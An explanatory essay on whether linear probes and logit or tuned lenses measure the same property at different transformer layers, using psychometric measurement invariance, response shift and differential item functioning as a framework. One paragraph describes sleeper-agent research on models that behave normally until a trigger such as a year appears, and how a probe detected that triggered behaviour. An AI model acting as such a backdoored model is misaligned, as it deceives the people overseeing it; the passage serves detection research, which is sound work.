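# Does the same probe measure the same property at different depths of a neural network?

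## What a probe reads and what it means to measure the same thing

A probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear one, that turns the internal activity of a neural network into a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true or an answer is deceptive. Researchers train probes on language models because the internal activity may carry information that the output doesn't. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can take a score after each layer and compare the scores. Psychologists make similar comparisons when they give one questionnaire to different groups, or to the same people in different years. Psychometricians have worked out when such comparisons are sound, and their central condition is called measurement invariance.

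Suppose a truth probe gives the statement "The Danube flows through Vienna" a high score at layer 10 and a low score at layer 30. Someone might conclude that the model first represented the statement as true and then as false.

That may be right, but the same two numbers could have other explanations. The later layers may have moved the information about truth to a different part of the activity, where a probe trained at layer 10 doesn't detect it. All statements, true or false, may score lower at layer 30 by a similar amount. The probe may never have tracked truth, only something that correlated with it in the training examples, such as how familiar a phrase is, and that may be what changed. And if the researcher trained a separate probe at each layer, the two probes may respond to different properties.

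### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but lets layers pass information to one another.

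Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network known as an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

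Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Applied to the Vienna case, the formula gives

$$h_{30} = h_{10} + (\text{everything that layers 11 to 30 added})$$

Whatever the probe picked up at layer 10 is still a term in the sum that makes up the residual stream at layer 30. This is the best reason to expect a probe to carry over between layers. Elhage and colleagues say that information stays in its part of the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They did see hints of deletion in some neurons and attention heads, which seem to write the negative of what is already there. Even without deletion, the twenty layers in between add other material, some of it along the direction that the probe measures.

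The layers of one model share a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But the rotation would have to be the same at every layer. The 500th number at layer 10 and the 500th number at layer 30 therefore lie on the same axis. We can't assume this for two separately trained models.

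### Building a linear probe and grading it

A linear probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a vector of weights that picks out a direction, and $b$ is a constant. The dot product measures how far the activation extends along $w$.

The simplest way to get $w$ is to collect activations for true statements and for false ones, average each set, and subtract the false average from the true one. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and at layer 10 true statements averaged (3, 1) and false statements (1, 1). The difference of means is then $w = (2, 0)$. Setting $b = -4$ puts the zero point halfway between the classes, so the average true statement scores 2 and the average false one scores −2.

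Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels in the training set as probable as possible. Unlike the difference of means, it can give little weight to a coordinate that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. If the two classes separate perfectly, the fit keeps improving as $w$ gets longer, and only a penalty on the weights or an early stop halts the growth. The difference between a score of 6 at one layer and 3 at another may therefore be due mostly to the fitting procedure rather than the statement.

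Researchers often grade a probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three true statements score 5, 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −4, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs (all except 1 against 2). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

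AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a shift in the scores between layers. In the two-number example, if layers 11 to 30 add (−2, 3) to every statement, true or false, then true statements average (1, 4) and false ones (−1, 4). The layer-10 probe gives these averages scores of −2 and −6. The average true statement now has the same score that the average false statement had at layer 10, but the gap between the classes is still four points and the AUROC is unchanged. A researcher who looked only at AUROC would miss that a typical true statement's score had changed sign.

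A very high AUROC also doesn't establish which property a probe measures. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024. MacDiarmid's team took the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts that had nothing to do with the trigger. In one pair, for example, the question was whether the model was doing something dangerous, and the answer was yes in one prompt and no in the other. The resulting direction detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The team attributed this to triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. That helps with detection, but it also means that a direction's success doesn't show which property it tracks.

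A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. The short note *Probes and Validity* ranks the possible claims by strength. A property is decodable if a probe recovers it, and the probe is selective if it does much better on the real labels than on random ones. The stronger claim that the information is causal also requires that changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour.

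### Three practices that share a name

Researchers who say they applied the same probe at every layer may mean any of three procedures, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Some researchers fit $w$ and $b$ once, at layer 10 for instance, and apply them unchanged at every other layer. This is the literal sense of "the same probe", and it assumes the property keeps its direction and its zero point. When the score drops, the researcher can't tell from the drop alone whether the property faded, the property changed direction, or the activations as a whole shifted.

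More often they freeze the recipe and fit new weights at each layer. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) is a typical case. Its authors average the activations over all tokens, fit a logistic regression at every layer, and record the layer where accuracy peaks. They also compute a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

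They then divide both figures by the maximum depth so that models with different numbers of layers can be compared. The formula also counts chance-level accuracy as weight, so a property that is equally readable at every layer and one that is readable at none both get a value of 0.5, the midpoint.

A curve of refitted accuracies shows how easily a fresh probe can recover a property at each depth. Barez and colleagues list comparing "encoding strength across layers" among the appropriate uses of probing, which seems right if encoding strength means this ease of recovery. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), probes trained to identify a text's language exceeded 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding, across six models. The authors infer that language information is a global property "preserved throughout model depth". Their result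 shows that some direction separates the languages at each layer, but that direction could differ from layer to layer.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Refitted probes that used the full activation vector could tell which of ten languages a word belonged to with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model. The authors then refitted the probes on only the directions that account for 98% of the variance. Accuracy fell to about 9%, where chance is 10%, in the middle layers of most BLOOM models, all the Qwen3 models and SmolLM3. Probes on the directions holding the remaining 2% of the variance reached 99% or more. The OPT and XGLM families showed no such drop. The authors conclude that language identity is "never destroyed, only relocated", but "relocated" here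 means relative to the directions of largest variance. If a few coordinates grow sharply in the middle layers, they will account for most of the variance, and language identity can drop out of the leading directions without having moved.

The recipe also includes the preprocessing, which can decide the outcome. *Don't Ask* (2026) built probes for states such as wellbeing and interest from a model's answers under two opposite system prompts. In Gemma 3, one coordinate accounts for a large share of the activation variance. Without a normalisation step to deal with this, the separation between the two poles collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers. That single oversized coordinate produced the Vienna pattern, high at one depth and low at another.

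The remaining practice is to align the layers before probing them. The researcher estimates a map from each layer into a common space, usually from the activations that the same inputs produce at different depths, and applies a single probe there. Fitted lenses, which translate activations into scores over the model's vocabulary, work this way. Alignment can correct for changes in where a property is represented, but a flexible enough map can also create agreement that was not present in the original layers, so the researcher has to justify the map rather than the probe.

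### Constructs, indicators and invariance

Psychometricians would say that all these scores are indicators. Depression can't be observed directly; it is a construct, a theoretical entity that a questionnaire is meant to reflect. The answers to items such as "cries easily" are its indicators. In the simplest model, with one construct, each answer follows

$$y = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the person's level of depression, $\lambda$ is the loading (how much the answer rises per unit of depression), $\tau$ is the intercept (the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero), and $\varepsilon$ is error.

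"Cries easily" is a standard example of a biased item. *Longitudinal change in restricted and repetitive behaviors from 8-36 months* explains that social norms may lead girls to endorse it more often than boys, which inflates girls' estimated depression. In the model, this is a difference in intercepts. If the loading is 0.5 for everyone and the intercept is 1.5 for girls and 1 for boys, a girl and a boy who both have a depression level of 2 will average 2.5 and 2 on the item. This half-point difference is unrelated to depression.

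Measurement invariance rules this out. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance and Updating the Practice*, give the formal definition:

$$F(y \mid \eta, g) = F(y \mid \eta)$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of the score and $g$ is the group. Under this condition, people with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in how depressed they are, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out. Psychometricians test the condition in four steps, each stricter than the last: configural, metric, scalar and strict invariance.

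Put layers in the place of groups and the model for a probe becomes

$$s_\ell = \tau_\ell + \lambda_\ell\eta_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$$

"The model changed its mind" is a claim only about $\eta$, that it was high at layer 10 and low at layer 30. In the two-number example, only $\tau$ changed, by −4. If the property moves to another direction, a frozen probe's $\lambda$ goes towards zero. If the probe responds to phrase familiarity, the equation is missing a second construct. One score per layer isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because each layer adds one observed number and several unknowns.

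Wu and colleagues also warn that the $\eta$ in a statistical model is a latent variable, which the analyst creates, while a construct gets its meaning from a theory and from its relations to other constructs. The same distinction applies to probes. Passing every invariance test would show at best that the latent variables are equivalent, and would not settle whether they should be called "truth".

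### Layers as repeated occasions

Wu and colleagues also count the same respondents at different times as "groups" in the definition. Layers are closer to this case than to a comparison of boys and girls, because the same inputs pass through all of them. The Vienna statement has a score at layer 10 and another at layer 30, much as a teacher has a stress score in one month and another two months later. Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque (2026), in *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, tested invariance over time with 237 elementary school teachers in Flanders, who filled in questionnaires on stress, emotional exhaustion and mood three times at two-month intervals. All three scales showed adequate invariance, so a rise in a teacher's score is reasonable evidence of a real rise in what the scale measures.

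Pairing the scores lets a researcher follow individual statements and not just averages, but because paired scores come from the same statement, their errors aren't independent. In a repeated survey, a person may interpret a question in the same unusual way from one month to the next. In a transformer, the dependence is more direct, since $h_{30}$ is the sum of $h_{10}$, including anything unusual about it, and the outputs of the layers in between.

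The result for the teachers may not hold elsewhere. Researchers seldom test for invariance over time. *Time and gender measurement invariance in the modified Calderon depression scale* reports that only 2 of the 17 studies in one meta-analysis of changes in depression had done so. When researchers do test for it, scales sometimes fail. In *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment*, the number of factors behind the clinicians' ratings of adolescents changed over the first few assessments, so the study stopped testing that scale for invariance. The patients' own ratings kept their structure, but the loadings changed. These patients are a better comparison for a transformer than the teachers are, because their treatment was meant to change them, just as layers are meant to change the representation.

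The analogy is weakest in its basic assumption that the same construct is there to be measured each time. A teacher answering the same questions in January and March is the same person, but each layer of a transformer has its own weights and performs its own computation. Nobody has shown that a single construct, truth or any other, exists at every depth. After one layer, the model has barely begun to combine "Danube" with "Vienna", and it may not yet represent the sentence as true or false in any way. In that case $\eta_1$ is undefined rather than low, though a probe will still return a number. The Change Lab's *Item Factor Analysis, Measurement Invariance + 2nd order Growth Model (ECLS-K)* (2022), a tutorial on tracking children's behaviour over three occasions, cautions that factors can have the same name on every occasion without measuring the same construct or sharing a scale. Likewise,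 labelling forty refitted probes "truth" doesn't show that they measure the same construct or share a scale.

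## What each kind of comparison between layers requires

Claims based on truth scores from layers 10 and 30 differ in how much has to stay constant between the layers. Little has to stay constant to claim that truth is readable at both layers, but much more does to claim that the model believed the average statement less at layer 30. Psychometricians sort such claims by which parameters of the measurement model have to be equal on both sides of the comparison.

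For a probe at layer $\ell$ that model is $s_\ell = \tau_\ell + \lambda_\ell\eta_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$, where $\eta$ will stand for the model's belief in a statement. Write $\alpha_\ell$ and $\psi_\ell$ for the mean and variance of belief across all the statements, and $\theta_\ell$ for the variance of the error. The scores at that layer then have mean and variance

$$\mu_\ell = \tau_\ell + \lambda_\ell\alpha_\ell, \qquad \sigma^2_\ell = \lambda_\ell^2\psi_\ell + \theta_\ell$$

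*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) gives the same equations for questionnaires with several items. It traces the hierarchy of levels to *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993), which defined weak, strong and strict forms. The weak form is now usually called "metric" and the strong form "scalar".

| Claim about layers 10 and 30 | Level | What has to be equal |
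|---|---|---|
| Truth is readable at both | Configural | Which indicators reflect the construct, but no numerical values |
| Belief differs between statements by as much at one layer as at the other | Metric | $\lambda_{10} = \lambda_{30}$ |
| The average belief rose or fell | Scalar | The loadings, and $\tau_{10} = \tau_{30}$ |
| The two readings are equally precise | Strict | The loadings and intercepts, and $\theta_{10} = \theta_{30}$ |

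### The four levels applied to probes

Configural invariance requires the same set of indicators to reflect the same construct at both layers. For probes, that might mean three truth probes, trained on statements about cities, arithmetic and animals, whose scores rise and fall together at layer 10 and again at layer 30. High AUROCs from two separately fitted probes don't establish this, since the probes may track different properties. With only one probe per layer, there is no pattern of indicators to compare. Configural invariance alone doesn't allow researchers to compare amounts, and Leitgöb and colleagues list the comparisons it permits across groups as "None".

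Metric invariance makes differences comparable. Take two statements, $a$ and $b$, at the same layer. Apart from error,

$$s_a - s_b = \lambda(\eta_a - \eta_b)$$

and the intercept has dropped out. If a true statement outscores a false one by 4 points at layer 10 and by 2 at layer 30, the gap in belief has halved, provided that $\lambda$ is the same at both. The same condition covers relations with other variables. Leitgöb and colleagues use the example of age and attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States, where metric invariance lets a researcher compare how steeply attitudes change with age. A researcher studying probes might compare how steeply truth scores rise with the frequency of a phrase in the training data.

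Average levels need the intercepts too. Given equal loadings, the change in the average score is

$$\mu_{30} - \mu_{10} = (\tau_{30} - \tau_{10}) + \lambda(\alpha_{30} - \alpha_{10})$$

Only the second term concerns belief. Scalar invariance sets the first to zero.

Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. Leitgöb and colleagues say that most applied studies don't test it, since comparisons of means and associations don't depend on it. Researchers who use probes have more reason to care, because they often use scores to classify statements. Suppose that true statements have an average score of 1 at both layers, that a score above 0 counts as "true", and that scores vary only through normally distributed error. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 at one layer and 2 at the other, about 84% of the true statements are classified correctly at the first layer and 69% at the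 second. Questionnaires with a few ordered answer categories raise a related problem. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) write in *Does strict invariance matter?* that researchers generally believe scalar invariance is enough to compare means on such items, but that this is only partly true.

All four levels concern populations of statements, whereas the Vienna example concerned a single statement. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* examines when people from different groups with the same test score have the same expected level of the trait. This requires scalar invariance, equal trait means and equal omega coefficients (omega is the share of the variance in a summed score that comes from the trait). For example, suppose a probe has an intercept of 0, a loading of 1 and an average belief of 0 at both layers. If belief and error are normally distributed, the expected belief for a given score is the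 score multiplied by its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from belief. A score of 2 then gives an expected belief of 1.8 at a layer with reliability 0.9, but 1 at a layer with reliability 0.5. So a statement can have the same score at two layers, with equal loadings and intercepts, and still support different conclusions about belief.

### One belief, three scores

Suppose the model's belief is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one at every layer, so that only the measurement changes between layers. The probe's intercept and loading may vary, and the error's standard deviation equals the loading.

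| Intercept | Loading | Score of a true statement | Score of a false statement | Error SD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.92 |

Belief in the true statement is 1 throughout, but the statement's score changes. If the first row is layer 10 and the second is layer 30, the score has crossed zero, and a researcher may report that the model came to disbelieve the statement. If the third row is layer 30 instead, the score has doubled, and the researcher may report growing confidence.

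AUROC doesn't give any warning. With normal, independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda(\eta_{\text{true}} - \eta_{\text{false}})}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The intercept doesn't appear in the formula. If $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\lambda$, the loading cancels as well, which leaves $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$ in all three rows.

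Error can naturally grow in proportion to the loading. A frozen probe's signal and noise grow together if the activations simply get larger with depth, as do a refitted probe's if its weight vector is longer. If the error doesn't grow with the loading, AUROC does change, but a rise could mean either that the probe is more precise or that the model is more confident. For example, when the loading is 2 and the error standard deviation is still 1, AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.998 because the probe is more precise, even though the model is no more confident than before.

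### Why one score per layer can't settle the matter

A researcher cannot infer the belief from the scores alone because the measurement model has too many unknowns. If the scores at a layer are normally distributed, their mean and variance describe the distribution completely, so the layer supplies only two numbers. The model has five unknowns at that layer: the intercept, the loading, the error variance, and the mean and variance of belief.

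Say that the scores at layer 30 have a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 2. All of these accounts fit perfectly:

| Account | $\tau$ | $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | $\psi$ | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief is negative | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Belief averages 1 and the scores have shifted | −1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Belief averages 1, and the probe has shifted and become less sensitive | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |

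Survey researchers have the same trouble with one-question measures. In *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, Padgett (2026) counts four unknowns but only two observed numbers in a model without an intercept, and five unknowns with one. The paper's example is a single question about happiness, asked in many countries. Indonesians tended to give higher answers, and Padgett writes that they may be happier or may tend to answer such questions higher. In India, either the question separated happy from unhappy people less well or people varied more in how they responded. Padgett's method produces estimates by adding assumptions, such as that the countries' average deviation is zero, and by penalising differences between countries. Padgett advises against using it where several items are available.

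Adding statements to the test set doesn't help, because it only estimates the same two numbers more precisely. Using the same statements at both layers doesn't help much either. Pairing the scores gives one new number, the covariance between layers, but adds two unknowns, the correlation between the beliefs at the two layers and the correlation between the errors.

A researcher can also estimate $\tau$ and $\lambda$ from the labels, but only by assuming that the model believed the same things equally strongly at both layers, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. If belief is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the true statements have an average score of $\tau + \lambda$ and the false ones $\tau - \lambda$. In the second row of the fixed-belief example, these averages are −0.5 and −2.5, which correctly gives $\tau = -1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. To avoid this circularity,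 a researcher needs either several indicators of the same belief or some statements for which constant belief is a safer assumption than it is for the rest.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Researchers who study organisations met this problem in the 1970s, when they gave employees questionnaires before and after training programmes. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three kinds of change that a different answer might reflect, which Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) explain in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*. Alpha change is real change in the thing measured. In beta change, the respondent recalibrates the scale, and so might rate identical behaviour 2 before the programme and 3 after it. In gamma change, the respondent understands the concept itself differently after the programme, so that "peer leadership", for instance, has a new meaning.

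Beta change can reverse the apparent effect of a programme. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a study by Howard and colleagues (1979) of an intervention meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the intervention had helped them. Howard's team suspected that the participants' standard for what counts as dogmatic had changed.

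In a network, alpha change between layers 10 and 30 would be a real difference in belief. Both misleading rows in the fixed-belief example are beta change, which Bedeian and colleagues divide into Type I, a constant displacement, and Type II, a change in the size of the units. It would be gamma change if the score reflected the familiarity of a phrase at layer 10 and its truth at layer 30. Beta or gamma change may come from the network or from the researcher's procedure, since refitting the probe at every layer can produce either one by itself.

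The types of change also determine the order of testing. In *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample*, Jabrayilov, Emons and colleagues (2017) match gamma change to a failure of configural invariance and beta change to a failure of metric or scalar invariance, and they insist on ruling out gamma change first. They compared the first and last questionnaires of 450 psychiatric outpatients in the Netherlands. The three-factor structure held up. One item, on interest in things, loaded most strongly on a different factor after treatment, and two items showed violations of metric invariance too small to matter for judging whether patients had improved. The result is encouraging, though the researchers had first set aside four items that fitted poorly with the others.

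Oort's procedure, described in *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, is another way to classify changes between occasions. A loading that is zero on exactly one occasion signals a changed concept, loadings that are non-zero but unequal signal changed priorities, and a changed intercept or error variance signals recalibration. With a frozen probe, this procedure can misclassify a changed direction as a changed concept. If the network represents truth along a different direction in another layer, the probe's loading may drop to zero there, even though the network may represent truth just as well. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* adds that changed priorities can be mistaken for recalibration, and vice versa. It also notes that these methods assume most respondents shift in the same way. For layers, the equivalent assumption is that most statements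 shift in the same way, so a shift confined to statements about rivers, for example, could go unnoticed.

Bedeian and colleagues propose a way to correct for beta change, and it shows what a reference point can do. Employees rate both how things are and how they would like them to be, before and after the programme. By the authors' definition, ratings of the ideal can't show alpha change, so the researcher uses them to work out how the scale has moved. A regression predicts each person's second set of ideal ratings from the first:

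$$Y' = a + bX$$

If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the scale hasn't changed. Otherwise the researcher puts the first rating of actual conditions into the equation and compares the result with the second rating.

The counterpart for layers would be a set of reference statements for which the researcher is willing to assume that the model's belief stays constant across layers. Suppose their scores give $a = -1.5$ and $b = 1$. A Vienna statement that scored 1 at layer 10 should then score −0.5 at layer 30 if the model's belief hasn't changed. If it scores −0.5, recalibration explains the apparent reversal. If it scores −1.5, recalibration leaves a one-point drop unexplained.

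The correction has two weak points. First, it works only if the shift affects the Vienna statement in the same way as the reference statements, just as Bedeian and colleagues assume that a person rates actual and ideal conditions on the same scale on a given day. Second, noise in the layer-10 scores flattens the regression line, so $b$ can be below 1 even when the units haven't changed.

### Partial invariance and differential item functioning

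Full invariance is rare in survey data. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén (1989) proposed partial invariance, which allows some items to differ between groups as long as enough of them don't. The usual rule is that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare means. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies have found this rule too lax, but Pokropek and colleagues later found in simulations that partial invariance works well under a range of conditions. With four truth probes at each layer, a researcher could let two differ between layers and base the comparison on the other two.

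Choosing those two requires finding the items with differential item functioning (DIF), such as "cries easily", which girls and boys may answer differently at the same level of depression. A real difference between groups in the construct itself is called impact, not DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish uniform from non-uniform DIF. In uniform DIF, the item favours one group by the same amount at every level of the construct, which corresponds to a changed intercept in the probe model. In non-uniform DIF, the amount depends on the level, which corresponds to a changed loading.

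Wallin and Huang give an example with five items that shows how much the choice matters. It carries over to five truth probes with loadings of 1. Suppose belief is the same at both layers and the probes' intercepts change by

$$(0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0.6,\; 0.8)$$

A researcher who picks the fifth probe as the anchor, the indicator assumed to work identically on both sides, sets its change to zero. The average belief now appears to have risen by 0.8, and the intercepts appear to have changed by

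$$(-0.8,\; -0.8,\; -0.8,\; -0.2,\; 0)$$

The three sound probes look faulty, while the worst one looks perfect. No amount of data would reveal the mistake, because both descriptions predict exactly the same scores. The same problem affects units of measurement. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, prove that once loadings can differ too, one can stretch the construct's scale in one group and adjust the item parameters to match without changing the likelihood of the data.

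A researcher without a trusted anchor can assume that most indicators are sound. In the five-probe example, the shift that minimises the sum of absolute DIF effects is the median of the five changes, which is 0, the right answer. But if three of the five probes had drifted by about 0.7, the median would have been about 0.7, and the method would have reported a rise in belief. The assumption is often reasonable for questionnaires, because item writers try to avoid biased questions. There's less reason to make it for probes that all take their input from the same residual stream, because anything a layer adds along a direction they share will shift them all together, and this method can't distinguish that shift from a change in belief.

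Some claims don't require an anchor. The fifth probe rose by 0.8 relative to the first under both descriptions, so a researcher can say that the two probes changed relative to each other between the layers, but not which of them changed.

### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

The standard view, which Meredith and later Roger Millsap worked out formally, is that comparisons between groups require invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues give the practical reason, which is that without invariance, two groups may have the same score but different levels of the construct, or different scores but the same level, as in the fixed-belief example.

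Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, think that researchers who compare countries give too much weight to failed invariance tests. They argue that on a scale with fixed endpoints, answers vary less in a country whose average is near the top. The items then correlate less, which lowers their loadings, so the test fails even if people in every country understand the questions in the same way. Welzel's team would judge a scale by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts.

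In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answered that factor models for ordered categories already deal with the endpoints, and that checking a scale against other variables presupposes comparable scores. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel's team replied that they had shown the artefact by mathematical proof and with data. They added that it didn't harm the explanatory power of their own index of emancipative values.

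For probes, the argument from arithmetic applies to probabilities but not to raw scores. Logistic regression turns raw scores of 1 and 3 into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, and raw scores of 4 and 6 into 0.982 and 0.998. The same two-point difference in raw score therefore produces a difference in probability that is fourteen times smaller in the second pair. A researcher who compares probabilities between layers may find unequal loadings only because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Comparing raw scores avoids this problem.

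Meuleman's side has the better case on external checks when the comparison is between score levels. Suppose a researcher validates a truth probe at each layer by correlating its scores with the model's final answers. Subtracting 1.5 from every score at layer 30 does not change the correlation, so the probe passes the check at both layers even though the apparent reversal is an artefact.

Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke (2023) argue against the requirement on different grounds. If items behave differently in different groups, they say, an average difference between the groups still exists, just as a drug has an average effect even if patients respond differently. They also object to partial invariance because it drops different items from different comparisons. In a network with forty layers, the comparison of layers 10 and 20 might use two probes, and the comparison of layers 20 and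 30 two others. They would rather keep every item, assume equal parameters to fix the scale, and count disagreement among items as extra uncertainty. They extend the argument to repeated measurements over time, which resemble layers more closely than separate groups do.

In the five-probe example, a plain average that follows this advice gives a rise of 0.28, while the median gave 0. The standard error of the average is about 0.17 if the spread among the probes is the only source of uncertainty. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would deny that the data can show which is right, because the answer depends on whether DIF is concentrated in a few items or spread over all of them, and five items are far too few to tell. That seems correct, and it weakens any claim that a statistical adjustment has recovered the "true" change between two layers. Bratt argues in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* that invariance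 is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of composite scores, a position between the camps.

Both camps could accept a curve of refitted accuracies, since it involves no claim about amounts of belief. They would disagree about how to interpret a fall in the average score. On the standard view, researchers can't read it as a fall in belief until they have shown at least partial scalar invariance. Under Welzel's approach, they could read it that way if the scores at both layers predicted the model's answers as a truth measure should. Under Robitzsch and Lüdtke's, they could do so for the average of a fixed set of truth probes, provided they reported the disagreement among the probes as uncertainty. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still ask for a non-statistical argument that the items are equivalent, and they concede that invariance tests usually miss a bias common to all items. A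 single probe doesn't meet their conditions either, because that uncertainty can't be estimated without other probes for comparison.

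## Fixed and trained lenses: the logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe scores one property, whereas a lens scores every token in the model's vocabulary. After the words "The capital of Austria is", a researcher can apply a lens to the activation at each layer and compare the scores for "Vienna", "Prague" and "the". At the last layer, the scores are the model's own prediction, so lens scores have a known end point, unlike truth scores. The logit lens uses one fixed map at every layer, while the tuned lens fits a separate map for each layer.

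### Decoding an early layer with the output matrix

The final residual stream is the stream after layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add. Write $u_k$ for what layer $k$ adds and $L$ for the number of layers. The model normalises the final stream (a step written here as $N$) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. This gives a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

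$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\, N\!\left(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\right)\right)$$

The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(h_\ell)\right)$$

The logit lens needs no training because it uses only the model's own weights. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit it to the blogger nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that the distributions decoded from GPT-2's successive layers converged fairly steadily on the final answer.

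Each row of $W_U$ works as a linear probe for one token. The model learned these probes for its last layer, and the logit lens applies them unchanged to earlier layers. It therefore assumes that every layer represents a given token along the same direction as the last layer. Although the layers share a set of axes, an early layer could encode the information that predicts "Vienna" along a different direction, and later layers could convert it to the one that $W_U$ detects.

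The assumption can also fail in a simpler way. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and, ignoring normalisation, the first is the logit for "Vienna" and the second is the logit for "Prague". The stream is (1, 2) at layer 10, and the later layers add (3, 0). The logit lens gives "Prague" 73% at layer 10, while the final output, (4, 2), gives "Vienna" 88%. If the later layers add (3, 0) after every prompt, whatever the country, the update carries no information about Austria, and the prediction appears to change only because the lens leaves out this constant.

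### Bias and echoes

Belrose and colleagues checked whether the logit lens favours some tokens over others on average. They averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text, did the same for the final layer, and compared the two averages by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\, \log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

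In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's output diverged from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token about a sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives it. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B diverge by only 0.0068 bits, though the models differ about 75-fold in size.

The lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the current input token rather than a plausible next word. After "The capital of Austria is", for example, the lens might return "is". A researcher who tracked one word's score through such a model would be measuring something about the input at some depths and something about the prediction at others. Organisational researchers call this gamma change, and correcting the scale cannot fix it. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried including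 the last transformer layer in the lens, which helped only partially.

These models are old, and the logit lens works better on many others, but the results still show that the output layer's coordinates can be the wrong ones for most of a network's depth.

### Why a predictable series can't be a belief

Belrose and colleagues argue that the bias rules out interpreting the lens's outputs as a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in. If a rational agent expects to be more confident tomorrow, it has reason to be more confident already. Its present probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later:

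$$p_{\text{now}}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{later}}(v)\right]$$

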